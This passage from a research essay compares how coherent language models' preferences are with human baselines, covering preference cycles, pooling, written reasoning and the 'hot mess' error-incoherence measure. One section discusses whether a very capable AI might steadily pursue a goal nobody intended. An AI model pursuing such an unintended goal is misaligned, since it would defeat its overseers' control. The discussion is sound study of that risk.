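The 14 points cannot be converted into a change in the CCEI because they come from questions chosen to provoke violations and cover several rules that GARP does not include. The repetition experiments and the reasoning retest use still other measures. No published study seems to have shown people their GARP violations, let them revise their choices, and calculated the CCEI before and after.

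The number of contradictions people correct would not be enough to predict their new CCEI either. Someone might have nine small contradictions, which alone would give a CCEI of 0.99, and one large one that lowers it to 0.80. Correcting all nine small ones would leave the score at 0.80, while correcting only the large one would raise it to 0.99.

Revision could raise an average score to at most 1. That would add 0.026 to the Americans' score across the four domains and 0.119 to the Dutch panel's, which would erase GPT-4's lead over the panel.

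## What in a model corresponds to a paid choice, a single person and time to think?

To compare a model with people tested under a given condition, a researcher has to put the model in a similar one. Some human conditions have a close counterpart in a model's settings. Payment is the hardest to reproduce because it works by offering people something they want.

### Telling a model it will be paid

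The simplest way to imitate payment is to mention it in the prompt. In the comparisons of people with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, researchers told the models, as experimenters tell people, that one round would determine their payment. But nobody paid the models, and they could not have spent the money. The human equivalent is a hypothetical choice in which people are told to imagine being paid.

Questions about money can also confuse a model about what the researcher wants. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the reasoning Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote when asked whether it preferred $20 or $30. The model wrote that it could not receive money, considered whether this might be the point of the question, and concluded that it should answer "indifferent". It then answered $30. This is only one example, but if the model had answered "indifferent", a coherence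 test would have recorded that as its preference.

A researcher could instead offer a model outcomes it seems to prefer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to improve models' performance this way and found no reliable effect. Their experiment measured only performance, so it doesn't show whether such rewards affect coherence.

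### Giving a model the task it picked

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made the choice itself take effect. They showed 20 models two options at a time, asked for an "A" or "B" on the first line, and had the model start on the option it had picked. The options came from three sources:

- batches of the same small task, one twice as long as the other, such as sorting 20 or 40 words alphabetically;
- questions to answer, mostly real ones from the website Quora, in 900 pairs;
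- work assignments from GDPval, a collection of tasks from real occupations, in 720 pairs.

The researchers compare this to experiments in which people do best by revealing their true preferences, except that the stake is the task instead of money. To save costs, they cut off the work assignments after 300 tokens (the word fragments in which models write), but the models did not know this when they chose.

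For the same amount of writing, models usually picked the shorter batch more often when the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The choices were therefore not arbitrary, but a systematic preference doesn't show that the outcome matters to a model the way money matters to a person. Someone who picks a dull task loses time they could have spent on something else, but it is unclear whether a model loses anything. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

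The experiments also can't show whether real consequences make a model more coherent, because all three required the model to start on the option it chose. A direct test would randomly vary whether the model has to do what it picks. The experiments did show that consequences don't eliminate careless-looking choices. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between two work assignments that it otherwise liked equally, the odds were 257 to 1 that it would pick the one listed first.

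### What models say and what they do

Researchers can compare a model's stated preferences with its behaviour even without a direct test of consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues cite several such studies. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) found a substantial gap between the values models stated and the actions they chose. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models agreed almost perfectly with one another about their values but often did not behave as they had said. Yamin and colleagues (2026) compared stated preferences with revealed ones and found only moderate internal coherence.

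It can be hard to tell which choices count as behaviour. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then told the models they controlled a trolley heading for five people and asked what they would do. Gu and colleagues treated the second answer as a revealed preference. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that the choice was still hypothetical, because the models had no reason to think a trolley existed.

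Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested behaviour closer to everyday use. They gave models a standard questionnaire about sexism, then asked them to write reference letters for men and women. Models with lower sexism scores tended to use more gender-stereotyped language in their letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low score but emphasised warmth in its letters for women.

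A gap like this doesn't make either set of answers incoherent. Someone who always says they prefer salad and always buys crisps may be consistent in both what they say and what they buy. But because of the gap, researchers should compare models with people on the same kind of evidence, whether that is stated preferences or actual behaviour.

### Training as the incentive

Developers reward a model during training by adjusting it so that the outputs they score highly become more likely. This resembles paying the model for many answers before the test begins. Some evidence suggests that such rewards improve coherence. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on whether its forecasts came true. Its related forecasts then contradicted one another less, although the training did not reward consistency directly.

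Training is a poor match for payment. A bonus makes people take more care over their next choice, whereas training changes the model beforehand and offers it no reward for its next answer. Training is more like long experience with feedback, such as professional traders have.

Researchers can also train a model directly for consistency. Andrews proposes penalizing the model by 1 minus its CCEI, so that it learns to avoid contradictions. Researchers would then learn little from a high score on the same kind of budgets, as with the economists who knew how to satisfy GARP. They would have to test the model on a different kind of choice to find out whether it had become more coherent in general.

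In Calford and Chakraborty's experiment, people took longer over a hard question when they were certain to be paid for it. This effect is easier to reproduce in a model than payment itself, because researchers can directly control how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. If payment improves people's choices by making them work harder, having a model write more reasoning may be a better substitute for payment than promising it money.

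### One conversation, one model or one role?

A human CCEI comes from one person answering a series of questions, usually once each and in one sitting. The nearest equivalent is one conversation in which a model answers each question once and can see its earlier answers, as GPT-4o did in the 2025 comparison with Americans. The role the model plays also matters, so Andrews recommends keeping it the same throughout each batch of questions.

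Researchers can also start a new conversation for every question. The model then can't stay consistent by copying its earlier answers, so this is a stricter test of whether it has a stable ranking. People's memories can't be cleared this way. If they answer the same question twice in one session, they may remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than a model that starts afresh.

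Running the same model many times isn't equivalent to sampling many people. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026) asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate someone's ability from sentences containing "even" or "only". It ran each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1. The model gave every "only" sentence the highest rating, 5, in every run, while people averaged 4.31.

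On a subset of the sentences, the model's answers hardly varied at any temperature from 0 to 2. Raising the temperature spreads out the probabilities a model already assigns, so it has little effect when nearly all the probability is on one answer. Brousse and Radpour point out that repeated runs vary around one fixed judgement, whereas people differ because they interpret the sentences differently. This was one model on one language task, and other models may vary more, but extra runs would still be observations of a single chooser.

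Using several models is closer to sampling people, but models often resemble one another. In the Quora experiment, the median correlation between two models' rankings of the question categories was 0.79. We may therefore learn less about the range of possible choosers from 20 models than from 20 unrelated people.

Another option is to give one model many invented personalities. Jung and colleagues warn that the results may then depend on which personalities the researchers chose. They treated each model as one individual instead, but say it is unclear which view is right.

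### How pooling removes cycles

Researchers often ask a model the same question several times and keep its most common answer. This can make a noisy chooser look much more coherent than it is. Suppose a chooser truly ranks A above B above C, but each pairwise choice independently goes wrong with probability *e*. A cycle can arise in two ways. Either only the choice between A and C goes wrong, or the other two go wrong and that one doesn't. The probability of a cycle is therefore

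e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

With an error rate of 10 per cent, 9 per cent of triples form a cycle. If the researcher instead asks about each pair five times and keeps the majority answer, that answer is wrong only when at least three of the five are wrong, which has a probability of about 0.0086. Using this number for *e* gives cycles in about 0.85 per cent of triples, roughly a tenth as many.

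| Chance that one answer is wrong | Triples with a cycle, one answer per pair | Triples with a cycle, majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.85% |
| 20% | 16% | 5.5% |
| 40% | 24% | 21.7% |
| 50% (random choice) | 25% | 25% |

If a researcher pooled a model's answers but asked people each question only once, a model that is wrong 20 per cent of the time would seem more coherent than people who are wrong 10 per cent of the time. The model would have cycles in 5.5 per cent of triples and the people in 9 per cent. A fair comparison requires the same number of answers per question from both.

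Setting the temperature to 0 can have the same effect as pooling. If a model answers with a single word and writes no reasoning first, temperature 0 always selects the more probable answer, as a majority vote over a very large number of runs almost certainly would. Temperature 0 therefore hides indecision that would be visible if the model answered once at a normal temperature. This seems to have mattered little for GPT-3.5, whose average CCEI hardly changed with temperature.

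Pooling removes only errors that vary from one answer to the next. If a model misreads a price the same way every time, or always picks the first option, pooling five of its answers won't remove the error.

### A ranking that appears only in the average

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooling answers to different questions can also produce a ranking that appears in none of the separate sets of answers. The researchers asked five models which of two one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing was morally worse. Each described a violation of one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care for others, which gave 21 pairs of principles. The researchers used six sets of descriptions, from the most to the least severe, and presented each pair in both orders. Each model therefore gave 12 sets of 21 choices, making 60 sets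 across the five models.

They did not sample any answers. Instead, they read the probability that the model assigned to each of the two options at the start of its reply, with reasoning switched off. They then asked whether each set of 21 probabilities fitted any of these descriptions:

| Description tested | Separate sets that fit | Models that fit after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time on every pair | 36 of 60 | 4 of 5 |
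| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 | 0 of 5 |
| A mixture of several rankings | 13 of 60 | 4 of 5 |

The 36 sets are well above chance, since a model that leaned at random on each of the 21 pairs would produce a single ranking in only about one set in 416. But many of the rankings were weak. DeepSeek V3.2 fitted the first description in nine of its 12 sets and the second in none. If a model follows its ranking only 60 per cent of the time on every pair, one sampled answer per pair gives cycles in 24 per cent of triples, almost as many as random choice. GPT-5.2 was the most decisive, with six of its 12 sets meeting the 90 per cent threshold.

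The rankings were also unstable. Of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, 26 gave a different ranking, or different violations, when the researchers changed only the order of the two descriptions. In one set, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and the second-least bad in the other.

When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models produced a complete ranking. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people had in an earlier human study. However, these averaged rankings matched none of the models' separate sets. An example with three options shows how this can happen:

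| | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Chooses B over C | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Chooses A over C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

Both sets contain a cycle. In the first, the model usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. In the second, it usually makes the opposite choice in each pair. The averages still form the ranking A, B, C.

Some of the variation between sets may be reasonable, because violations of the same principle can differ in how wrong they are. The averaged ranking may also partly reflect severity, since human raters had judged the physical care violations worse than the loyalty violations at every level. Neither explanation makes it reasonable for a ranking to change when only the order of the options changes.

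Wasson and colleagues note that human studies also pool answers, because researchers can estimate a person's choice probabilities only from repeated answers. If a human score is averaged over many descriptions, the right comparison is the model's averaged score. The model's result from a single set corresponds to one person's answers to that set.

### Noise around one ranking, or several rankings?

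The cycle arithmetic assumes one ranking with independent errors. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had seven open models compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each model saw every pair in four wordings and both orders, several times each.

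If every item has one fixed score and each choice adds independent noise, choices should be more consistent when the scores are further apart. Someone who picks A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Chawla and colleagues compared how often and how badly the models broke this rule with what random noise would produce. In nearly every case, the violations were too large for noise to explain. They were significant in every case when the researchers looked only at answers to the same wording in the same order.

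In one example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

A chooser can break the rule without its preferences forming a cycle. For example, it might pick A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because A and C are hard to compare. It would still rank A first, B second and C third. The test therefore rules out only a particular kind of noise, and a chooser that fails it may still have a single ranking.

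Chawla and colleagues propose that AI models switch between several rankings, each coherent by itself. They fitted a statistical model that allows up to five rankings, and in most cases it predicted choices between unseen pairs at least as well as one with a single ranking. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B's choices required only one ranking, while those of DeepSeek-R1 14B, a model trained to reason in writing, required nearly five.

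Different rankings don't necessarily reflect different values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations, one ranking placed Denver third and another placed it 41st. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States, so the model seems to have been wrong about a fact. The researchers also acknowledge that correlated errors across items could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence that the inferred rankings exist inside the models.

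This is compatible with the finding by Wasson and colleagues that a mixture of rankings fitted only 13 of 60 sets. They tested whether a mixture fitted the probabilities exactly, and a mixture can fail that test yet still predict better than one ranking, which is what Chawla and colleagues tested. The studies also used different models and questions, and only Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off throughout.

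Chawla and colleagues analysed human answers to the moral dilemmas in the same way and found three rankings. One, with 59 per cent of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, and another, with 26 per cent, protected doctors and executives. These answers came from many people, so the rankings may belong to different individuals. A mix of rankings could therefore indicate disagreement between coherent people in the human data but inconsistency in the model. To compare a model with one person, researchers would need many answers from each individual.

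### Judging a model by the human spread

Jung and colleagues did collect data from individuals. They gave 150 Americans questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then the same items in different words, and calculated the share of each person's answers that stayed the same. They also gave both versions to 17 models, five times each, and counted a model as acceptably consistent if all five runs fell within the normal human range.

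Most models passed. The exceptions were all on the racism questionnaire, where Gemma 3 1B and 4B fell below the range in every run, Llama 3.1 8B in three runs, and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychological experiments, in one.

Rewording can slightly change a question's meaning, so even a careful person may change some answers. Comparing a model with the spread of human scores allows for this better than comparing it with the average. But the pass mark was so low that a model could pass while being less consistent than nearly everyone in the sample. The researchers used a standard rule for outliers, which sets the lower limit below the middle half of the scores by 1.5 times the width of that half. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about one person in 300 falls below this limit.

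When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, they used a different standard, perfect consistency. They cited earlier studies in which this change had little effect on people, but did not test it on their own participants. Most models fell well short. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28 per cent on the one about racism. Most people would probably do better, but the study didn't measure by how much.

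### Written reasoning as time to think

The best evidence on thinking time in models comes from Tak and colleagues, who tested models with and without written reasoning on four axioms of expected utility. They scored each axiom by the share of cases that satisfied it. Two of the axioms, transitivity (no preference cycles) and independence, were also among the rules that Nielsen and Rehbeck tested on people. The third, completeness, requires the model to make the same choice when the two options swap places. The fourth, continuity, requires it to switch only once between a gamble and a sure amount as the chance of winning the gamble's better prize rises.

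Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering complied more often, across model families and sizes. The researchers could switch reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 model, which makes that comparison cleaner. The two versions of Olmo 3 they compared were trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference between them.

Some of the improvement may come from better arithmetic. In the continuity and independence tests, the researchers told the models to maximize their monetary gain. A model choosing between $20 for sure and a gamble on $30 or $10 can then calculate which is worth more on average. So these two tests partly measure whether a model can work out the right answer for a given goal. The other two tests often left the goal open, so they are better evidence of whether a model has stable preferences of its own.

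Reasoning also didn't remove every inconsistency. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for the least it would accept for an object and the most it would pay for it, its selling prices were lower on average than its buying prices. People usually do the opposite, which leads to missed trades. A trader can exploit the model's pattern. If the model would pay $10 for a mug and sell it for $8, the trader can sell it the mug, buy it back and keep $2. Andrews also cites Paleka and colleagues (2025), who found substantial contradictions between related forecasts even in models that reasoned at length.

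Written reasoning is a reasonable match for the time people take before they answer, but nobody knows how many words of it equal the short time that the Americans in the GPT-3.5 comparison spent on each choice. Those people could at least compare the two prices in their heads. A model with reasoning switched off has to commit to an answer with the first word of its reply, which is closer to a snap judgement. An ordinary human answer therefore probably lies between the answers a model gives with and without reasoning.

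Revision is a different kind of deliberation. To match Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, a researcher would have to show a model its own contradictions and ask it to reconsider. Andrews mentions a somewhat similar forecasting system by Alur and colleagues (2025), in which a supervising program reconciles different forecasts of the same event. A human score taken before revision would be the wrong baseline for such a system.

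### Which settings match which conditions

The table pairs each human condition with the nearest model setting.

| Human condition | Nearest model setting | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical choice | A question with no consequences, with or without a promise of payment | The model may treat the promise as false or irrelevant |
| Incentivized choice | The model has to carry out the option it picks | Nobody knows whether the outcome matters to the model |
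| Experience with feedback | Training on the outcomes of earlier choices | Training may have targeted the test itself |
| One person answering each question once | One conversation in a fixed role, with one answer per question at a normal temperature | Small |
| The same person asked again later | The same question in a new conversation | People may remember their first answer |
| A sample of different people | No close match | Runs of one model share its judgement, models resemble one another, and invented personalities depend on the researcher |
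| A snap judgement | Reasoning switched off | A person can still do some silent thinking |
| An unhurried answer | Written reasoning before the answer | Time and length of reasoning have no common unit |
| Revision after seeing a contradiction | The model sees its conflicting answers and can change them | Both people and models may change their answers only to comply |

The conditions also interact. A model that writes out its reasoning at a normal temperature may follow a different line of argument in each run, so its answers can vary even if it always picks the most probable word at the end. A researcher who takes a majority vote across runs gives the model both time to think and the benefit of pooling. The matching human score would come from asking people to consider each question carefully on several occasions and keeping each person's most common answer.

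## Does the baseline change the claim that capability makes AI more or less coherent?

Studies disagree about whether AI becomes more coherent as it becomes more capable. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found more coherent preferences in more capable models, and Wang, Lobanova and colleagues later found the same. But *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) found that larger models' mistakes were sometimes less consistent than smaller models'.

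Both claims are based on comparisons between models, so a different human score would not reverse either. It could change when models seem to overtake people. If the human score varies with the task, it could also change whether models seem to gain on people or fall behind.

### Preference cycles in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two described outcomes they preferred. The outcomes included receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues instead had 20 models start work on the option they picked. They offered each pair of options once, then measured how often sets of three options formed a preference cycle. They compared this rate with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability. The models' scores ranged from 12 to 57.

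A negative correlation in the table means that more capable models had fewer cycles.

| Options | Models included | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to answer | All 20 | -0.67 | -0.65 |
| Questions to answer | 14 without strong position bias | -0.60 | -0.43 (not significant) |
| Work assignments | 13 without strong position bias | -0.25 (not significant) | -0.22 (not significant) |

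With every model included, the correlation for work assignments was between -0.41 and -0.63 on six other measures of capability. It weakened considerably once the researchers removed models that strongly favoured one position in the list. They removed any model whose bias would make it pick one position at least 76 per cent of the time when it had no preference between the two options.

Position bias creates cycles because the researchers randomized the order of the options. A model that always picked the first option would in effect choose at random, and a quarter of its triples would form cycles. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, since a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable if the question is how a model behaves when it sees each pair once. But a user could remove much of the bias by asking about each pair in both orders, so the filtered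 results are a better guide to whether capable models have more orderly preferences apart from position bias.

The filtered results are also imprecise because they cover only 13 models. The margin of error around the correlation of -0.25 runs from about -0.70 to 0.35, which includes the correlations for the full set. More capable models also had stronger preferences, even after a statistical correction for position bias. The correlation between capability and preference strength was 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for work assignments. Stronger preferences reduce cycles even if the ranking stays the same.

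Capability is also hard to separate from written reasoning in this sample. The six most capable models could all reason before answering, while the six least capable ran without reasoning. On average, models that reasoned had less than half as much position bias as those that didn't. Tak and colleagues found that written reasoning improves coherence, so some of the apparent effect of capability may come from reasoning.

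Other kinds of coherence may not improve with capability. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) argue that a model can reason well and still choose incoherently. They asked twelve models to choose between investments and answer in one word. The models' preferences almost never formed cycles, but moving an option within the list could change how much a model valued it. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

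### Mistakes that vary from run to run

Hägele and colleagues measured something quite different. They asked whether a model that makes a mistake makes the same one every time. For each question with a known answer, they split the model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error across all the questions. A score of 0 means every error is systematic, and 1 means every error comes from inconsistency.

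The formula is simplest for their programming tasks, where each piece of code either passes a test or fails it. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence on that test is therefore

p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p,

which is just the pass rate. The table applies this to four invented models and compares it with repeat consistency.

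| Model | Failures | Error-incoherence | Two runs give the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same two tests in ten | 20% | 0 | 100% |
| Passes every test 80% of the time | 20% | 0.80 | 68% |
| Passes every test 99% of the time | 1% | 0.99 | 98% |
| Always fails every test | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The third model is much more consistent than the second, but its error-incoherence is higher because its few remaining failures are all unpredictable.

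This also explains how both claims about capability can be true of the same model. Suppose a model has one stable ranking of several options, and its chance of choosing against that ranking falls from 20 to 1 per cent. The share of triples that form cycles then falls from 16 to about 1 per cent, but error-incoherence rises from 0.80 to 0.99 if the ranking counts as the right answer.

### Reasoning length, difficulty and size

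Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, and companies have since released far more capable models. They used tasks that included science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, and usually collected at least 30 answers to each.

The researchers' clearest finding was that error-incoherence was higher on questions that led models to reason for longer or take more actions. These questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers had much higher error-incoherence, though they were about as accurate.

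This still doesn't prove that long reasoning makes models inconsistent. On some questions, a short argument may support only one option while longer arguments can support several, so longer answers would vary more whether a person or a model wrote them. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The results for size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but larger Llama 3 models were not more error-incoherent than smaller ones on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

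In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so the larger models came closer to the minimum but had higher error-incoherence.

### Objections to the definition

Critics objected that this measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer gets a perfect score, and a model can get a worse score by eliminating its systematic errors. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used "incoherence", while a later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues explain that they wanted to describe what a model's errors look like, separately from how often it makes them. This answers the objection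 to the measure, but it also means that the results don't show models becoming less coherent overall.

Another objection was that the paper overemphasized cases where larger models did worse, although on most groups of questions larger size reduced error-incoherence or made little difference. The revised post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", which fits the results better.

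The most disputed step is generalising from exam questions to the behaviour of future AI. Hägele and colleagues suggest that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Critics replied that a model usually gets a science question wrong because it lacks the ability to answer it, so such errors are weak evidence about whether a very capable system would pursue a bad goal consistently. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks with well-defined right answers, which limits what it can show about open-ended or hidden goals.

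### A survey of reputations

The idea behind this work came from a survey by the machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023). He had acquaintances list 60 well-known AI models, people, animals and other organisms, and institutions. Five raters then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. All the raters had or were working towards PhDs, and he did not tell them his hypothesis.

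Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Raters also judged AI models much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. However, the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot study with suggestive results.

The survey's wording may explain some of the disagreement, because it covered both how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed goal and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A large company that pursues many goals efficiently could rank low on the first and high on the second. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that clever animals may look less coherent only because people understand fewer of their actions. In *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, Jakub considers the survey and the arguments around it too weak to support the conclusions of Sohl-Dickstein's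 post.

The survey's rankings measure the reputations of both people and machines, so they do not provide a human baseline. Raters judged well-known people by what they knew or believed about them, and nobody gave those people a set of choices and counted the contradictions. A politician whose changes of mind make the news might rank below a more erratic person who attracts less attention.

Hägele and colleagues include this survey in their results and reverse its coherence rankings to represent error-incoherence. But the raters did not judge what share of anyone's errors came from variance, so the survey is not independent evidence about that measure.

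### What a different human score changes

Suppose a company releases a model every year, and each scores 0.03 higher on the CCEI than the last. The table compares these invented scores with two real human averages, 0.881 for the Dutch panel and 0.980 for the Americans who made choices about risk.

| Year | Model's CCEI | Lead over the Dutch panel | Lead over the Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.865 | -0.016 | -0.115 |
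| 2 | 0.895 | +0.014 | -0.085 |
| 3 | 0.925 | +0.044 | -0.055 |
| 4 | 0.955 | +0.074 | -0.025 |
| 5 | 0.985 | +0.104 | +0.005 |

The models overtake the Dutch panel in year 2 and the Americans in year 5. But their lead over each group grows by the same 0.03 a year, because subtracting a fixed number from every score doesn't change the differences between the scores.

If models improve by b a year, switching from a human score of h₁ to one of h₂ moves the crossing point by

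(h₂ − h₁) / b years.

The two human scores differ by 0.099, so models improving by 0.03 a year would cross them 3.3 years apart. If models improved by only 0.01 a year, the crossings would be almost ten years apart, so the choice of baseline matters most when progress is slow.

The choice of human baseline does not change the published trends. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues used the logarithm of each model's cycle rate to calculate the correlation of -0.67. Dividing every cycle rate by the same human rate would subtract the same number from every logarithm, so the correlation would still be -0.67 whichever people the researchers had tested. In the 2023 survey, deleting every person from the list would not change how each rater ordered the machines.

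A fixed human score can still hide a trend if researchers report only whether each model beats it. Four of the five invented models beat the Dutch average, but only the last one beats the American average. If people had averaged 0.80, all five would beat that score and the results would not show the steady improvement.

The studies behind the two claims can't yet show when, if ever, AI crosses the human baseline for coherence. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues list the lack of a human baseline among their limitations. The only people in the work by Hägele and colleagues are the raters in the 2023 survey and the famous people they ranked.

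### When the question is whether models resemble people

If researchers measure how close models are to people, their choice of a fixed human score can reverse the trend. In the table above, each model is closer to the American average than the one before, but from year 3 onwards each is also further from the Dutch average. A researcher could therefore report that models are becoming more or less human-like, depending on which people they used as the baseline.

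In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of resemblance by giving models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families questions that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. One pair of questions came from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing.

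Both questions offer $1,500 for sure or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first question and the gamble in the second, which violates expected utility theory. Bini and colleagues counted an answer as human-like if it was irrational and matched most people's choice. The table gives their examples of how scores changed within a model family.

| Type of question | Older model | Newer, smaller model | Newer, larger model |
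|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences: human-like answers out of 6 | Claude 2: 1 | Claude 3 Haiku: 3 | Claude 3 Opus: 4 |
| Beliefs: rational answers out of 10 | Gemini 1.0 Pro: 2 | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 10 |

More capable models were more like people on questions about preferences and more rational on questions about beliefs. Two longer tasks gave similar results. When forecasting a series of numbers, smaller models overestimated how long each change would last, as people do, while larger ones were close to the truth. When deciding how much to invest in a stock, larger models responded more than smaller ones to visually striking parts of its price chart, which also influence people.

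The evidence is limited because it covers few questions and only models from 2023 and 2024. The rise in human-like answers also doesn't necessarily mean that rational answers became less common. Bini and colleagues had a third category for answers that were neither, so some models may have moved from erratic answers to human-like ones.

This study compares models with human answers, but only with the majority answer to each question, which is a weak measure of how coherent individuals are. If 60 per cent of people give the majority answer to each of two questions, as few as 20 per cent may give both. The majority answer might also differ between samples. Professional traders show the Allais paradox less often than students do, so a model that moves towards the students' answers might be moving away from the traders'.

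### When people's scores change with the task

A baseline can also affect the trend when the human score isn't fixed. People may become less coherent on harder tasks, just as models do. For instance, people's average CCEI fell by 0.027 when Chen and colleagues reworded the prices. The next table uses invented error-incoherence scores for one model and two groups of people. The last two columns give the model's score minus each group's, so a positive number means the model's errors are less consistent than that group's.

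| Task | Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Model minus group 1 | Model minus group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | -0.20 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | -0.10 |
| Hard | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.20 | -0.20 |

The model's errors become less consistent as the tasks get harder in both comparisons. The model gets worse relative to group 1 but better relative to group 2, because group 2's errors become inconsistent even faster.

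This matters for claims about capability because people tend to give more capable models harder work. If researchers test each new model on harder tasks, the change in its lead over people depends partly on how much those tasks affect people's coherence. A human score from the original, easier tasks would make the new models look less coherent relative to people than they are.

The baseline condition can affect this comparison too. Suppose payment helps people stay consistent on hard tasks but makes no difference on easy ones. A paid group and an unpaid group would score the same on easy tasks, but the unpaid group's errors would be less consistent on hard ones. As tasks got harder, a model's coherence could therefore fall relative to the paid group's but rise relative to the unpaid group's. Fitzgerald warns about this kind of interaction.

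### Measuring people's mistakes in the same way

To measure how consistent people's errors are, researchers would have to ask each person the same questions many times. If they pooled one answer from each of many people instead, they would mistake disagreement between people for inconsistency within each person.

Hägele and colleagues needed about 30 answers per question to get stable estimates from a model. With 100 questions, that would mean 3,000 answers from each person. John Hey's participants answered 100 questions in each of five sessions, for a total of 500 answers each.

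Using fewer answers per question would make people look too consistent. A person's average is calculated from the same answers whose spread is being measured, so the measured variance tends to be too small. With R answers to each question, the squared-error version of the measure captures on average only (R − 1)/R of the true variance. If variance truly accounts for 60 per cent of a person's error, two answers per question would give about 30 per cent, five would give 48 per cent and 30 would give 58 per cent. A researcher who asked people twice and a model 30 times could therefore find a large difference where none exists. Using the same number of answers for both would avoid this.

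Memory would cause a similar problem, so researchers could spread the sessions over weeks and mix the repeated questions with new ones. They would also have to wait until the end to tell people which answers were right, or people would learn from one session to the next.

The questions would also need to match. For the science and general-knowledge questions, Hägele and colleagues changed the worked examples before each question, so the variance they measured includes sensitivity to those examples. They also asked every model except Qwen3 to give a probability for each option, which let the model express doubt instead of guessing. People would need the same changing examples and chance to express doubt. If researchers recorded how long people took to answer each question, they could check whether people's slower answers vary more, as models' longer ones do.

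## By what principle should the baseline be chosen?

One principle for choosing a baseline is to test people and models under the same conditions, which means asking both the same questions the same number of times. A researcher could instead compare the model with people at their best, or with the people whose work it would take over. A researcher could also use no people and judge the model against the axioms, or report several human conditions side by side.

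### Testing people and models in the same way

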